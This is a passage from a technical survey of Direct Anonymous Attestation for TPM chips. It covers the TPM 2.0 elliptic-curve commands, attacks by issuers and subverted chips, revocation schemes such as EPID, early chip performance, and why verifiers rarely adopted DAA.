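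DAA replaces opening with a choice about linking. Chen writes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, a summary of a talk on the scheme, that users can choose whether a particular verifier may link their signatures. A verifier can limit this choice by refusing to serve chips that use a random base. But even a verifier that insists on a fixed base learns only a pseudonym, which the issuer cannot use to identify the chip's endorsement key.

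### The elliptic-curve version in TPM 2.0

A TPM 1.2 chip could run only the RSA-based scheme. Brickell and Jiangtao Li then developed EPID, a much more efficient variant of DAA that uses elliptic curves, and the Trusted Computing Group switched to elliptic curves for TPM 2.0. The group also reduced the chip's part to a short Schnorr proof, which the host extends into a complete DAA signature. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) called this idea "rather beautiful" but listed serious faults in how the specification carried it out.

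The chip holds a secret key tsk and a public key ḡ^tsk, where ḡ is a fixed generator. It contributes to a signature as follows.

1. The host calls Commit with a group element g and a basename. The TPM picks a random number r and returns three values: E = g^r, K = H(basename)^tsk and L = H(basename)^r. H is a hash function whose output is an element of the group.
2. The host asks the TPM to hash the message together with the opening values of the proof. The TPM returns the hash c and marks it as safe to sign if it is willing to attest to the message.
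3. The host calls Sign with c, and the TPM returns s = r + c·tsk.

K is the pseudonym, which is always the same for a given chip and basename. Anyone can check the answer s with two equations, g^s = E · (g^tsk)^c and H(basename)^s = L · K^c. These have the same form as the two equations in the example modulo 23, and show that the chip computed K from the same secret as g^tsk.

This small core supports several schemes because they all need the chip to prove the same thing, that it knows tsk. They differ in the form of the credential, which the host can handle alone. One family takes its name, LRSW, from the four cryptographers who introduced its underlying assumption. Brickell, Chen and Li (2008), in *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation*, published a DAA scheme of this kind. In the version by Camenisch and colleagues, the credential consists of four group elements,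 a, b, c and d, with

b = a^y, d = b^tsk and c = (a · d)^x,

where x and y are the issuer's private keys. (The element c here is not the challenge.) The host raises all four elements to the same random power, which makes them unrecognisable to the issuer but preserves the relations between them. The verifier checks the relations that involve x and y with a pairing, a function that can compare exponents without revealing them. It then remains to show that d = b^tsk and K = H(basename)^tsk, which is the chip's two-equation proof.

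The other family relies on the q-strong Diffie-Hellman (q-SDH) assumption. Its credentials contain extra random numbers, so the host has to extend the chip's proof to cover them, but these schemes handle attributes such as expiry dates more efficiently. The same chip commands can also protect keys for electronic cash and for U-Prove, another privacy-protecting credential system.

This flexibility created a weakness, however. Because the host may choose any g, it can use the chip to raise an element of its choice to the secret power, by computing

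g^tsk = (g^s / E)^(1/c).

The host can feed the result back in as the next g and build a long sequence of powers that makes tsk easier to find. On one widely used type of 256-bit curve, this can reduce the strength of the key from 128 bits to 85. The weakness also threatens the anonymity of old signatures. An anonymous signature contains a random element and the same element raised to the power tsk. Malicious software that later takes over the host can submit the first element to the chip. If the chip returns the second, that shows this chip made the signature, even though the host was honest at the time.

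Camenisch and colleagues proposed that the chip either use its fixed generator or compute g itself by hashing a string from the host, so that the host can no longer submit an element of its choice. The existing LRSW schemes would not have worked with this restriction because the issuer chose b in a way that no hash could reproduce. The researchers therefore redesigned Join to derive b from a hash as well.

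### Who must be honest

DAA provides several guarantees, each of which depends on different parties. The table below combines the conditions from Camenisch and colleagues with those from Smyth, Ryan and Chen's *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (2015).

| Promise | Issuer | Host | TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a genuine chip can produce an attestation | Must be honest | May be corrupt | Must be honest |
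| A verifier can link two signatures by one chip under the same basename | Must be honest and limit the credentials each chip receives | May be corrupt | May be corrupt |
| Nobody can tell which chip signed | May be corrupt, if all chips use the same issuer key | Must be honest | Must be honest, except in the design proposed in 2017 |

A verifier has to trust a DAA issuer as much as a Privacy CA, because either could certify keys held in software. A dishonest issuer could also give one attacker a new credential for every signature, so that no two signatures could be linked. As the last row shows, DAA's advantage is that the owner does not have to trust the issuer, though this depends on a condition that turned out to be important.

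### Issuers that give chips different keys

The designers had already considered that an issuer might cheat by choosing Z, R₀ or R₁ incorrectly, which might expose the chip's values. The issuer therefore has to publish a proof that all three are powers of S. Each host can check this proof once, or rely on a representative of the users to do so.

In 2007 the security researcher Carsten Rudolph described an attack that this proof does not detect, because every key the issuer uses is correctly formed. An issuer has a long-term key, from which the TPM derives f, and shorter-term keys, with which it creates credentials. It certifies the shorter-term keys itself, so that it can replace them without forcing every TPM to change its secret. Rudolph pointed out that an issuer could use a different shorter-term key for each chip and record which endorsement key went with it. A verifier needs the issuer's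 shorter-term key to check a signature, and if the verifier tells the issuer which key worked, the issuer can look up the chip.

Leung and Mitchell, of Royal Holloway, University of London, and Chen replied in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (2007) that the attack was unlikely to succeed in typical use. They first considered an issuer that wants to identify everyone. With a million chips, it would need a million keys and would have to make all of them available to every colluding verifier. If verifiers took the keys from a directory, they might have to try up to a million on each signature. Any honest verifier that kept a log would also soon notice that one issuer was using a suspicious number of keys.

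The argument about the verifier's workload is the weaker part of this reply, because Rudolph assumed that the chip's owner sends the issuer's key certificate along with the signature, so the verifier knows immediately which key to use. The argument about detection is better, but it applies only to mass surveillance. Leung and colleagues accept that an issuer interested in a single user needs just two keys, one for the target and one for everybody else. An honest verifier might notice that one key hardly ever appears, but the target has no way to tell.

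They proposed two remedies. In the first, an outside certification authority certifies the issuer's shorter-term keys as well as its long-term key. This stops the issuer from creating keys at will, but the owner then has to trust the certification authority not to approve too many, and DAA was meant to avoid relying on a single third party in this way.

The second remedy is an auditor who counts how many chips have received credentials under each key. After Join, each chip reports the key under which its credential was issued. The more chips share a key, the harder it is to tell which one made an attestation, so a count of three would worry an owner where a count of a thousand would not. To prevent false reports, the auditor can require each chip to authenticate with its endorsement key. The auditor then learns which chips exist, but not which attestations they make. Chips could instead report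 anonymously with a DAA signature, but a dishonest issuer could then invent chips to inflate the count.

Rudolph's objection therefore still holds for a few targets, unless owners can confirm that the issuer gave them all the same key. In their 2015 analysis, Smyth and colleagues define privacy only for chips that accept the same parameters from the issuer.

### Issuers and verifiers with the same basename

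Another attack required no special keys. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, noticed that the original protocol computed the base for Join and the base for Sign in the same way, by hashing the digit 1 followed by a basename. If the issuer and a verifier use the same basename, the two bases are equal, and so are the pseudonyms:

N_I = ζ_I^f = ζ^f = N_V.

The issuer saw N_I next to the chip's endorsement key during Join. When the verifier shares N_V with the issuer, the issuer can identify the chip. This breaks the promise that the issuer and verifier learn nothing by working together, though only for signatures that use a basename rather than a random base.

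The two parties could arrange this deliberately, but it could also happen without bad intent. An online service might act as issuer when a customer registers and as verifier whenever the customer logs in, and it would naturally use one name for both. The 2015 paper adds that if the chip's identity was visible during Join, even an eavesdropper could carry out the attack just by comparing the pseudonyms.

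The fix changes a single digit, so that the chip hashes the basename with 0 in Join and with 1 in Sign. The bases then differ even if the basenames are the same. Smyth and colleagues tested both versions with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. It found an attack on the original protocol in 39 seconds and took 26 seconds to verify that the corrected one satisfied their definition of privacy. This result is reassuring but limited, because the model assumes perfect cryptography and treats the host and the TPM as a single honest party.

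Brickell, Camenisch and Chen had published a security proof for DAA, but it did not prevent this mistake. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues later warned in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* that insecure DAA protocols could satisfy the existing security definitions. In *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited* (2016), Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann found errors in the proofs of several schemes from the q-SDH family. An error in a proof removes a reason to believe that attackers cannot identify chips, though it does not by itself give them a way to do so.

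### Chips built to reveal their identity

In all the attacks by issuers, the TPM follows the protocol. An owner cannot check that it does, because the chip arrives with its software installed and its outputs look random. A manufacturer could build a chip that passes every test and still reveals its identity in each signature.

The 80-bit nonce that a TPM 1.2 chip adds in Sign would be a convenient place to hide this information, because the host passes it to the verifier as part of the signature. A serial number needs only 30 bits to distinguish a billion chips. The chip could encrypt its serial number and use the result as the nonce, which would look random to anyone without the manufacturer's key. It could also leak its 208-bit secret f over three signatures, which would let the manufacturer sign in the chip's name.

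The original TPM 2.0 commands did not include such a nonce. Other researchers suggested adding one to repair a gap in the security proof, but Camenisch and colleagues objected that this would open a hidden channel. They considered the danger realistic after revelations about subverted cryptographic standards and tampered hardware. In their solution, the chip and the host create the nonce together.

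1. During Commit, the TPM chooses a nonce n_t and sends the host a hash of it, so that it cannot change its choice later.
2. The host chooses its own random nonce n_h and sends it to the TPM with the Sign command.
3. The TPM uses the combination n_t ⊕ n_h, where ⊕ compares the two bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. It then reveals n_t.
4. The host checks n_t against the hash and puts only the combined nonce in the signature.

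If the host picks n_h at random, the combined nonce is random whatever the chip does. The host also adds its own random number to r, because a dishonest chip could otherwise hide information in it.

Removing the hidden channels is still not enough if the manufacturer knows tsk. It could compute H(basename)^tsk for every chip it has sold and see which one matches the pseudonym in a signature. Camenisch and colleagues therefore split the secret. The host chooses a second key, hsk, and the issuer signs the sum tsk + hsk without seeing it. The host turns the chip's pseudonym K into

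K · H(basename)^hsk = H(basename)^(tsk + hsk),

and adds c·hsk to the chip's answer s. The manufacturer doesn't know hsk, so it cannot compute the final pseudonym. The host still can't sign alone, because it doesn't know tsk.

With these changes, anonymity depends only on the host. This is much better for the owner, who can inspect the host's software or compile it from source but cannot examine the inside of the chip. A dishonest TPM can still refuse to sign. The researchers also assume the chip can communicate only through the host, so a chip with a hidden radio would defeat the scheme.

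The proposal needed only small changes to existing commands, and its authors included engineers from Intel and the TPM maker Infineon. By the time it was published, the Trusted Computing Group had accepted some of the changes for the next revision of TPM 2.0 and was reviewing the rest. However, because the key is split, a verifier can no longer recognise a chip's signatures from an extracted tsk alone and also needs the host's share.

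## Excluding a compromised chip and linking its attestations

A Privacy CA can refuse to serve a rogue chip because it knows the chip's endorsement key. A DAA verifier can't identify the chip and must rely on the pseudonym in the signature. In the original scheme this is N = ζ^f, where f is the chip's secret and ζ is the base. A verifier can test N against the published secrets of rogue chips, a procedure called rogue tagging, or count how often the same N appears. The test works with any base, but the count requires a fixed one, which also lets the verifier link an honest chip's visits.

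### The pseudonym in small numbers

This example again uses arithmetic modulo 23, and the chip's secret is f = 7. A bank uses the base 4 and sees 8, the remainder of 4^7 = 16,384. A shop uses the base 9 and sees 4, the remainder of 9^7 = 4,782,969.

When the chip returns to the bank, it shows 8 again, so the bank recognises it. If the bank and the shop compare records, they find an 8 and a 4, and nothing tells them that the two belong together. (With numbers this small they could try all eleven possible exponents. A real f has 208 bits, and computing it from N is infeasible.)

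Suppose someone extracts the chip's secret, 7, and publishes it. The bank computes 4^7, gets 8, and rejects the chip. The shop computes 9^7, gets 4, and also rejects it. Neither needs to know the chip's endorsement key or its owner. An honest chip with the secret 3 shows 18 to the bank and 16 to the shop, so it passes both tests.

The test also works if the chip picks a new base each time, because the signature includes the base. With base 2 this chip shows 13, and with base 3 it shows 2. The verifier raises each base to the power 7 and finds a match both times.

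No authority has to certify the list of published secrets. Camenisch points out that whoever discovers a complete stolen key, including the numbers A, e and v, can publish it, and anyone can then check that it satisfies the issuer's credential equation. A malicious party therefore cannot get an honest chip excluded by inventing an entry. Camenisch also expected the test to take little computation, because the list would be short, the exponents have only about 200 bits, and a verifier can check many entries together.

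However, publishing the secret harms the owner's privacy, because anyone who stored the chip's old signatures can now run the same test on them and link them all, including those from before the theft. Rogue tagging in DAA therefore lacks backward unlinkability, which *Lara* (2025), a paper on anonymous authentication, defines as earlier uses remaining unlinkable after revocation.

### How often to change the base

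A random base prevents both linking and counting, while a fixed base derived from the verifier's name allows both. A fixed base also lets the verifier permanently refuse a pseudonym it distrusts, even without knowing the secret behind it. A single base for all verifiers would let them combine their records. Camenisch rejects this because it would leave the user with almost no privacy.

Changing the base at intervals limits how long a server can link a chip's attestations. Ge and Tate, in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, call this variable anonymity and suggest forming the base from the server's name and the date. The server can then link a chip's visits within one day but not from one day to the next. If too many requests arrive under one pseudonym, the server can suspect a compromised chip and refuse further service.

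That refusal lasts only until the base changes. Suppose the bank uses the base 4 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. On Monday it blocks the pseudonym 8 for excessive use. On Tuesday the same chip has the pseudonym 4, and the bank cannot tell that this is the chip it blocked. Changing the base more often gives honest owners more privacy, but it also lets a blocked thief return sooner under a new pseudonym.

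Counting also works only for each verifier separately. Suppose a thief sells one extracted key to a thousand people, each of whom uses it once a day. A verifier that receives all thousand daily visits will notice. But if the buyers spread out evenly over a hundred verifiers, each verifier sees ten visits a day, which could come from one busy owner. The verifiers cannot add up their counts, because each sees a different pseudonym. They could agree on a common basename, but then they could also link every honest visitor's visits across all of them.

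A verifier could try to cheat by choosing related bases. If it uses 4 on Monday and 4^3 (which reduces to 18) on Tuesday, the chip shows 8 on Monday and 6 (18^7 reduced) on Tuesday. The verifier cubes Monday's pseudonym, gets 8^3 = 6, and knows that the same chip has returned. Lueks, Alpár and colleagues describe this attack in *Fast Revocation of Attribute-Based Credentials for Both Users and Verifiers*. They prevent it by having the user's device compute the base itself, by hashing the verifier's name and the current period, so that the verifier cannot know how two bases are related.

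They also show that a base fixed for each period makes long revocation lists much easier to handle. Belgium's national identity card system had revoked more than 375,000 credentials in a country of just over ten million people. With random bases and a list of that length, a verifier would have to compute 375,000 powers for every visitor. If all visitors use the same base for a day, the verifier can compute the list once that day and check each visitor with a simple lookup.

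In their scheme, a revocation authority computes this list, so the verifier receives only the day's pseudonyms, never the secret values, and cannot use them to link visits on other days. The authority also sorts each list, because a constant order would let the verifier match today's entries with yesterday's. This protects the owner of a lost card well, but does little for the owner of a chip whose secret a thief has already published.

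Periods also require everyone to agree on the time, an assumption that *Lara* criticises in several existing schemes. If a device accepts a wrong date from a dishonest verifier, it may show a pseudonym it has used before.

### Counting visits without linking them

Camenisch's 2004 proposal, which separates the counting of requests from the service, lets a verifier limit use without being able to follow an honest chip. It does so with a one-time certificate, which he calls a frequency certificate. To tie this certificate to one chip, the issuer adds a number k, unique to each chip, to the DAA credential:

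Z ≡ A^e · R₀^f₀ · R₁^f₁ · R₂^k · S^v (mod n).

The number k can come from the endorsement key or from anywhere else, as long as no two chips share it. The procedure then has two stages.

1. The chip signs for the counting party under a fixed base. The party tests the pseudonym against the list of published secrets and checks how often it has appeared lately.
2. The host picks a random string, hashes it together with the name of the verifier it wants to visit, and sends a commitment that hides both the hash and k. It proves that this k is the one in the DAA credential.
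3. The counting party signs the commitment and adds an expiry date. It has now certified a visit without learning which verifier the visit is for.
4. Later, the host shows the verifier the random string and the expiry date. The verifier rejects any string it has seen before, which prevents a second use.
5. The chip and the host prove, under a random base, that they hold both a DAA credential and a one-time certificate for this verifier and string, and that both contain the same hidden k.

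If one party counts requests for many verifiers, it also catches a thief who spreads his requests among them, because they all arrive under one pseudonym, but it still misses a thief who stays below the limit.

A certificate's expiry date and time of use can both compromise the chip's privacy. If the date is too precise, the counting party and the verifier can use it to match the certificate with its use, so Camenisch recommends giving only the day, or no date at all. A host that uses a certificate a second after requesting it is also easy to recognise, especially on a service with little traffic. Camenisch's security argument assumes that hosts avoid this. The argument is informal, but he expected a full proof to follow easily from the one for DAA.

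### Why the issuer cannot find a chip it knows is compromised

The issuer may learn that a particular chip is compromised without obtaining the chip's secret. It knows the chip's endorsement key and recorded its pseudonym N_I during the Join protocol, but neither helps it find the chip's signatures.

In the small example, let the issuer's base be 6. The chip with the secret 7 showed the issuer 6^7, which reduces to 3. The bank has a signature with the base 4 and the pseudonym 8. To link this signature to the chip, the issuer would have to recognise that 8 is the same power of 4 as 3 is of 6. In a group of realistic size, this is infeasible under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption.

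Balfe and colleagues observed in 2008 that a DAA issuer cannot link an endorsement key with a DAA credential, which complicates revocation. More exactly, the issuer knows which credential it gave to which endorsement key, but cannot recognise the credential in use. The issuer can refuse to give a compromised chip new credentials, as Ge and Tate note, but the old credential remains valid.

The protection against tracking by a dishonest issuer therefore also prevents an honest issuer from excluding a thief. An issuer can work around this in several ways, but all of them have significant drawbacks.

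The issuer can withdraw its public key and give new credentials to every chip except the compromised one. *Lara* calls such strategies global, because all users must renew their credentials whenever one of them loses the right to use the system. With a hundred million chips in use, the issuer would have to replace nearly all of their credentials to exclude one compromised chip.

The issuer can use credentials that expire and refuse to renew the compromised chip's. *bpK#* (2026), a paper on pseudonyms for national identity systems, outlines such a method, in which the authority's signature on a user's key includes a counter that rises at regular intervals. The method requires the authority to be somewhat more active, and immediate revocation still needs another method. If a hundred million chips each renewed once a month, the issuer would handle about 39 requests a second, and a thief could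 keep using a stolen key for up to a month.

Lueks and colleagues describe another option, an escrow agent that keeps a copy of a secret value from every credential and releases a credential's value to the revocation authority when it sees sufficient evidence of abuse. The agent could also link all the actions of any user, revoked or not, so a chip's owner would have to trust it as much as a Privacy CA.

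### Revoking a chip by its signature

Brickell and Li designed EPID to exclude a chip without knowing its secret or letting anyone open its signatures. The first version used the same RSA-based credentials as DAA, with a random base for every signature. A revocation manager, who may also be the issuer, publishes a list of pairs (Bᵢ, Kᵢ), the base and pseudonym from each suspicious signature. To sign, a chip must prove for each pair on the list that its secret did not produce that pair.

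For one pair, the proof works as follows.

1. The chip picks a random number x and computes U = Bᵢ^x, V = Kᵢ^x and W = U^f.
2. It proves that it computed all three correctly, and that f is the same secret as in its new signature.
3. The verifier rejects the signature if V = W.

Suppose the list contains the pair (4, 8), which came from the chip with the secret 7. An honest chip with the secret 3 wants to sign, and picks x = 5:

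| | Honest chip, f = 3 | Listed chip, f = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| U = 4^5 | 12 | 12 |
| V = 8^5 | 16 | 16 |
| W = U^f | 12^3 = 3 | 12^7 = 16 |
| Result | V and W differ, so the verifier accepts | V and W are equal, so the verifier rejects |

The listed chip cannot avoid detection by choosing another x, because its V, (4^7)^x, always equals its W, (4^x)^7. The random x prevents verifiers from linking an honest chip's signatures. If the chip simply sent 4^f to show that this number was not 8, it would send the same number with every signature.

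Nobody learns the secret 7 in this process, so the revoked chip's older signatures stay unlinkable to each other. EPID therefore protects the owner's privacy better than rogue tagging does. It also lets every verifier reject a chip that only one of them suspected. Under DAA with a fixed base, the bank can block the pseudonym 8, but it cannot tell the shop which pseudonym to block.

EPID also lets the issuer exclude a chip that it later finds is compromised. When a chip joins, the issuer stores the pseudonym the chip showed and the proof that came with it. To exclude the chip, the issuer sends this record to the revocation manager, who adds the pseudonym to a second list. The issuer still cannot find the signatures the chip has already made, but verifiers with the current list will reject any new ones.

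Whoever controls a revocation list could use it to trace an honest chip. If they sent the chip a list containing only one old signature, its refusal to sign would show that it had probably made that signature. The chip therefore accepts only lists that the revocation manager has signed, and the manager must check each reported signature and the evidence against the chip before adding the signature to a list. Brickell and Li prefer this to a manager who can open signatures, because the owner would never find out that a signature had been opened. With a list, a chip can check whether it is listed and stop before signing, so an owner whose chip is not listed knows that nobody can trace it.

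### The cost of long lists

The price of this method is that every honest chip has to answer for every rogue one. Brickell and Li count the exponentiations, the slowest operations in the scheme. Testing a signature against n₁ published secrets takes n₁ exponentiations, all by the verifier. With n₂ entries on the list of signatures and n₃ on the issuer's list, the chip and the verifier must each perform about

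6n₂ + 2n₃

exponentiations, plus a small constant. Entries on the issuer's list are cheaper because they all have the same base, so the chip can use one x for all of them.

Their example is a group of 10,000 members, of whom at most 2 per cent are revoked. If all 200 entries are signatures, the chip and the verifier each need about 1,200 exponentiations for one attestation. With the key sizes in the 2007 scheme, each entry also adds 638 bytes to the signature, so 200 entries add about 128 kilobytes. A list as long as Belgium's would require more than two million exponentiations on each side.

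Brickell and Li propose two ways to keep the revocation lists short. The issuer can divide the chips into smaller groups, each with its own public key and lists, but the verifier then learns which group a chip belongs to. Alternatively, the issuer can start a new group when the list grows too long and let every unrevoked member join. A thief whose stolen key is not on any list can also join. If members prove their old membership anonymously, he might use the stolen key to obtain several new ones.

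Tamper-resistant hardware allows a simpler check for some revocations. When a user has left an organisation or abused a service but the chip is sound, the chip can check the list and report whether it is listed. Even a dishonest owner cannot make a sound chip report this falsely. The check takes one exponentiation for an issuer's entire list, or one for each entry on a list of signatures. Brickell and Li thought that most revocations would be administrative, as when a driver's licence expires. The check does not work against an extracted key, because a thief can use it in software that imitates the chip and gives a false report. Extracted keys need the full proofs, which are practical only if extraction is rare.

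Later versions are more efficient, but their signatures still grow linearly with the number of entries on the revocation list. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, kept revocation by published key and by signature in a more efficient scheme. Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, give the size of an EPID signature as 8 + 5n group elements for a list of n signatures. Their own scheme needs 28 + 2n, which is smaller once the list has seven entries. With 200 entries, the sizes are 1,008 and 428 group elements.

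Signature-based revocation also conflicts with one way of securing the TPM 2.0 commands. To prove that it did not make a listed signature, the chip must raise that signature's base to the power of its secret key, but doing this for any element the host supplies weakens the key. Camenisch and colleagues criticise an earlier fix because it would have ruled out signature-based revocation, which the Trusted Computing Group requires. Another approach derives every base from a string and lists the string instead of the base, so the chip can compute the base itself.

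Revocation remains expensive in anonymous systems generally. *bpK#* still reports in 2026 that it often brings substantial computational and procedural overheads.

### Revocation through a Privacy CA

A Privacy CA can exclude a compromised chip without this mathematics. It can look up which AIKs it certified for the compromised endorsement key and revoke their certificates. The hard part is informing everyone who relies on those certificates.

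One revocation leads to others, which Balfe and colleagues call a cascading revocation. It covers the AIK certificates and any other keys that an authority certified based on an AIK, such as the key a computer uses for secure web connections. Several authorities, perhaps in different countries and with no contract between them, would have to learn of the compromise quickly and act on it.

In 2008 there was no global infrastructure for this, and neither of the usual methods suited it well. An authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, but verifiers have to find the right list, and it may be out of date. Verifiers can instead ask the authority online about each certificate, but authorities typically charge per query, and it was unclear who would pay. One query could also lead to several more. To check a key for web connections, a verifier would ask the authority that certified it,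 which would ask the Privacy CA, which would ask the authorities responsible for the chip, the computer and their conformance to the standard.

Verifiers would also need a way to judge an authority's revocation statements, since a malicious Privacy CA could issue false ones. Balfe and colleagues did not know what form this would take. DAA has an advantage when a chip's secret is public, because anyone can check the stolen key against the issuer's public key. It loses that advantage when a compromise is only suspected, and EPID's revocation manager must then judge the evidence much as a Privacy CA would.

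The designs differ most in what they can do with partial knowledge of a rogue chip:

| What someone has discovered | Privacy CA | DAA, random base | DAA, fixed base | EPID, random base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's secret key | Authority revokes the chip's certificates | Every verifier can reject the chip | Every verifier can reject the chip | Every verifier can reject the chip |
| Only which endorsement key is compromised | Authority revokes the chip's certificates | Issuer can refuse new credentials, but the old one still works | Issuer can refuse new credentials, but the old one still works | Issuer reports the chip's Join record, and every verifier can reject the chip |
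| One suspicious attestation | Authority can trace it to the chip and revoke all its certificates | No remedy | The verifier that received it can block the pseudonym | Manager lists the signature, and every verifier can reject the chip |
| Unusually heavy use | Authority can count requests | Nobody can see it | Each verifier can count its own visits | Nobody can see it |

The entries for the Privacy CA hold only if it has kept its records and verifiers receive its revocations. EPID nearly matches it in the first three rows without giving anyone the power to identify honest chips. EPID does worse in the last row unless the verifier requires a basename. According to Faonio and colleagues, a verifier can do this with the version of EPID in Intel's SGX, which runs code in a protected part of the processor. Using a basename restores the verifier's ability to count, but also its ability to link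 the visits of honest chips.

### A stolen key that nobody has noticed

All the revocation lists depend on someone discovering or suspecting a compromise, so a key that a thief extracts and keeps secret is on none of them until that happens. Brickell and Li raise this as a weakness of DAA with random bases, and EPID only partly removes it. EPID can exclude a chip whose key remains secret, but only after someone has reason to suspect one of its signatures. The signature provides no reason for suspicion because it is valid and looks like any other.

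Suspicion that a chip has been compromised therefore has to come from outside the cryptography. A service might discover that a supposedly protected film or password has leaked and trace the leak to one session, whose signature it can then report. A thief who leaves no such evidence can continue indefinitely.

Balfe and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that attackers would compromise TPMs before long. Manufacturers had to keep the chips cheap, which limited their resistance to tampering, and the Trusted Computing Group had designed the system mainly to resist software attacks. A program with a compromised chip's keys and credentials could report any software, including a clean system on a computer full of malware.

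While the theft remains unknown, a verifier that accepts random bases is in much the same position as if every chip shared one key. Each signature came from either a genuine chip or a thief, but the verifier cannot determine which. Once someone discovers the theft, one new entry on a list excludes the thief and leaves the honest chips working as before, which would not be possible with a shared key.

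Until then, the number of stolen keys is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose a million honest chips each send one attestation, and a thief with a single stolen key sends 100,000. Only one key in a million is compromised, but about 9 per cent of the attestations are false. If the verifier had insisted on a fixed base, it would have noticed the thief's attestations at once, because all 100,000 would have carried the same pseudonym.

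If the secret later becomes public, a verifier that has kept its records can find all 100,000 of the thief's attestations, whatever bases the thief used. The search will also return any attestations that the chip's rightful owner sent to the same verifier, and the verifier cannot tell from the pseudonyms which are the owner's. By then it has also acted on the false attestations, and it cannot take back a password or document that it released to the thief.

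## Why Direct Anonymous Attestation was rarely used

Most TPMs can make DAA signatures, but hardly any verifier seems to have asked for one. The most lasting cause was probably that few services wanted remote attestation of any kind, so few needed an anonymous form of it. The usual explanations are that early chips were too slow, that nobody set up the issuers, and that researchers found faults in the TPM 2.0 version. Each holds for some period or product, but DAA stayed unused even where one of these obstacles had been removed.

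### Support in chips and use by verifiers

In 2017 Camenisch and colleagues put the number of chips with DAA in the millions. Most later chips support it too. In *TPMScan* (2024), Svenda, Dufka and colleagues studied 78 versions of TPM firmware from six manufacturers. Of the versions whose functions they recorded, 89 per cent offered ECDAA, the elliptic-curve form of DAA.

A chip cannot use DAA to prove that it is genuine until an issuer gives it a credential, and the credential is useless until a verifier accepts it. In *Is DAA (direct anonymous attestion) being used?*, a July 2016 post to a cryptography mailing list, the network engineer Radia Perlman wrote that none of the deployed uses of TPMs that she knew of involved DAA. Her examples were BitLocker, which encrypts a computer's disk, and software that makes the TPM act as a smart card. Neither requires the chip to convince a stranger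 that it is genuine, so neither needs DAA.

Stronger evidence comes from the firmware study, in which two versions of Nuvoton's firmware produced ECDAA signatures that were not valid under any published revision of the TPM specification. They may have followed revision 1.35, which the researchers could not find. One of the two versions had passed a formal security evaluation. If verifiers had been checking ECDAA signatures from these chips, somebody would probably have noticed the problem before the academic survey.

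None of this proves that nobody used DAA, since a company could run it on its own network without telling anyone, and no public body counts attestations. But DAA researchers seem to have had few deployments to report. *Direct Anonymous Attestation in the Wild*, a 2019 conference talk by Casey, Chen and colleagues, covered DAA in the real world under two headings, one on a use case for vehicles and the other on the challenges of implementation.

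### How slow the early chips were

Dietrich's *Anonymous Client Authentication for Transport Layer Security* has the best measurements for TPM 1.2. He wanted a computer to prove anonymously, while opening a secure web connection, that it contained a genuine TPM. He wrote a small DAA library in Java and timed it on chips from three manufacturers and on a software emulator, averaging 100 runs of each protocol. The Infineon chip was in an HP desktop with a 2.5 GHz Pentium processor, and the other two were on Intel motherboards.

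| TPM | Join (seconds) | Sign (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | 56.7 | 37.7 |
| ST Micro | 44.6 | 33.4 |
| Intel | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Software emulator | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The Infineon and emulator figures cover only the TPM's part. The host added about 0.14 seconds to Join and 0.3 seconds to Sign. Dietrich also used a variant of DAA that needs fewer calculations than the Trusted Computing Group's version, so the standard scheme would probably have been slower.

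The TPM chips were slow at mathematics that an ordinary processor could handle. The emulator did the TPM's share of a signature more than 500 times faster than the Infineon chip. Each modular exponentiation took a chip between two and eight seconds. The chips also had so little memory that the host had to store the DAA keys in encrypted form and load them again for every signature. Loading four values at about 1.5 seconds each took up six of the ST Micro chip's 33 seconds. Intel's TPM was faster because it was part of the motherboard's chipset, while ST Micro's was essentially a smart card controller attached to the motherboard.

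A 38-second wait is too long for a login, so Dietrich suggested that the TPM sign a temporary key in advance. That key would then sign the connection, which takes one or two seconds. An idle computer with the Infineon chip could sign about 95 such keys an hour, not counting the time to create them. Dietrich thought anonymous credentials were already efficient enough to use with Intel's chip.

TPM 2.0 removed most of the delay. Svenda and colleagues' timings for ECDAA signing range from about 0.07 seconds on a Nuvoton chip to 0.22 seconds on one from STMicroelectronics. The best figure for a whole signature, including the host's work, comes from *Direct Anonymous Attestation with Optimal TPM Signing Efficiency* (2018), in which Yang, Chen and colleagues designed a scheme that requires only one exponentiation from the chip. They benchmarked the necessary commands on an Infineon TPM 2.0, and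 a signature took about 144 milliseconds, or 65 if the chip did part of the work beforehand. They described the scheme as about twice as fast as existing ones, which would therefore need roughly 0.3 seconds.

Slow signing therefore explains why few people would have built a service on DAA in its first decade. It does not explain why there is still no sign that verifiers adopted DAA after 2015, when manufacturers began to certify TPM 2.0 chips and signing became more than a hundred times faster.

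### Missing credentials, issuers and customers

A DAA issuer, like a Privacy CA, needs evidence that a chip is genuine, and in 2008 only Infineon's chips came with an endorsement certificate. Owners could have had their keys certified after purchase, but according to Balfe and colleagues' ETISS paper, other authorities might not have recognised the certificates. Balfe and colleagues also knew of no computer whose design a testing laboratory had certified as meeting the standard.

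Unsettled liability rules were also a factor, because similar uncertainty had raised the cost of earlier certificate systems. If authorities accept one another's certificates without written policies, the whole arrangement is only as secure as the least trustworthy authority.

A DAA issuer deals with each chip only once, so it could charge for its service only once per chip. The obvious candidate for issuer was the chip's manufacturer, which could add the cost to the price of the chip if customers wanted the feature.

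One likely reason DAA was rarely used is that the attestations themselves were of little use. The PCs of 2008 had a TPM but lacked other parts of the design, such as the fixed code that takes the first measurement. Researchers had also shown that a fairly simple hardware attack could reset the TPM's registers without restarting the computer, which let the owner fill them with any values. Even an accurate record was hard to interpret. Every software update changes the measurements, and the order in which a user installs updates can matter too, so a verifier would have needed reference values for an enormous number of legitimate configurations. A verifier could use DAA to confirm that a genuine chip had signed the record, but still could not tell whether the record was accurate or described acceptable software.

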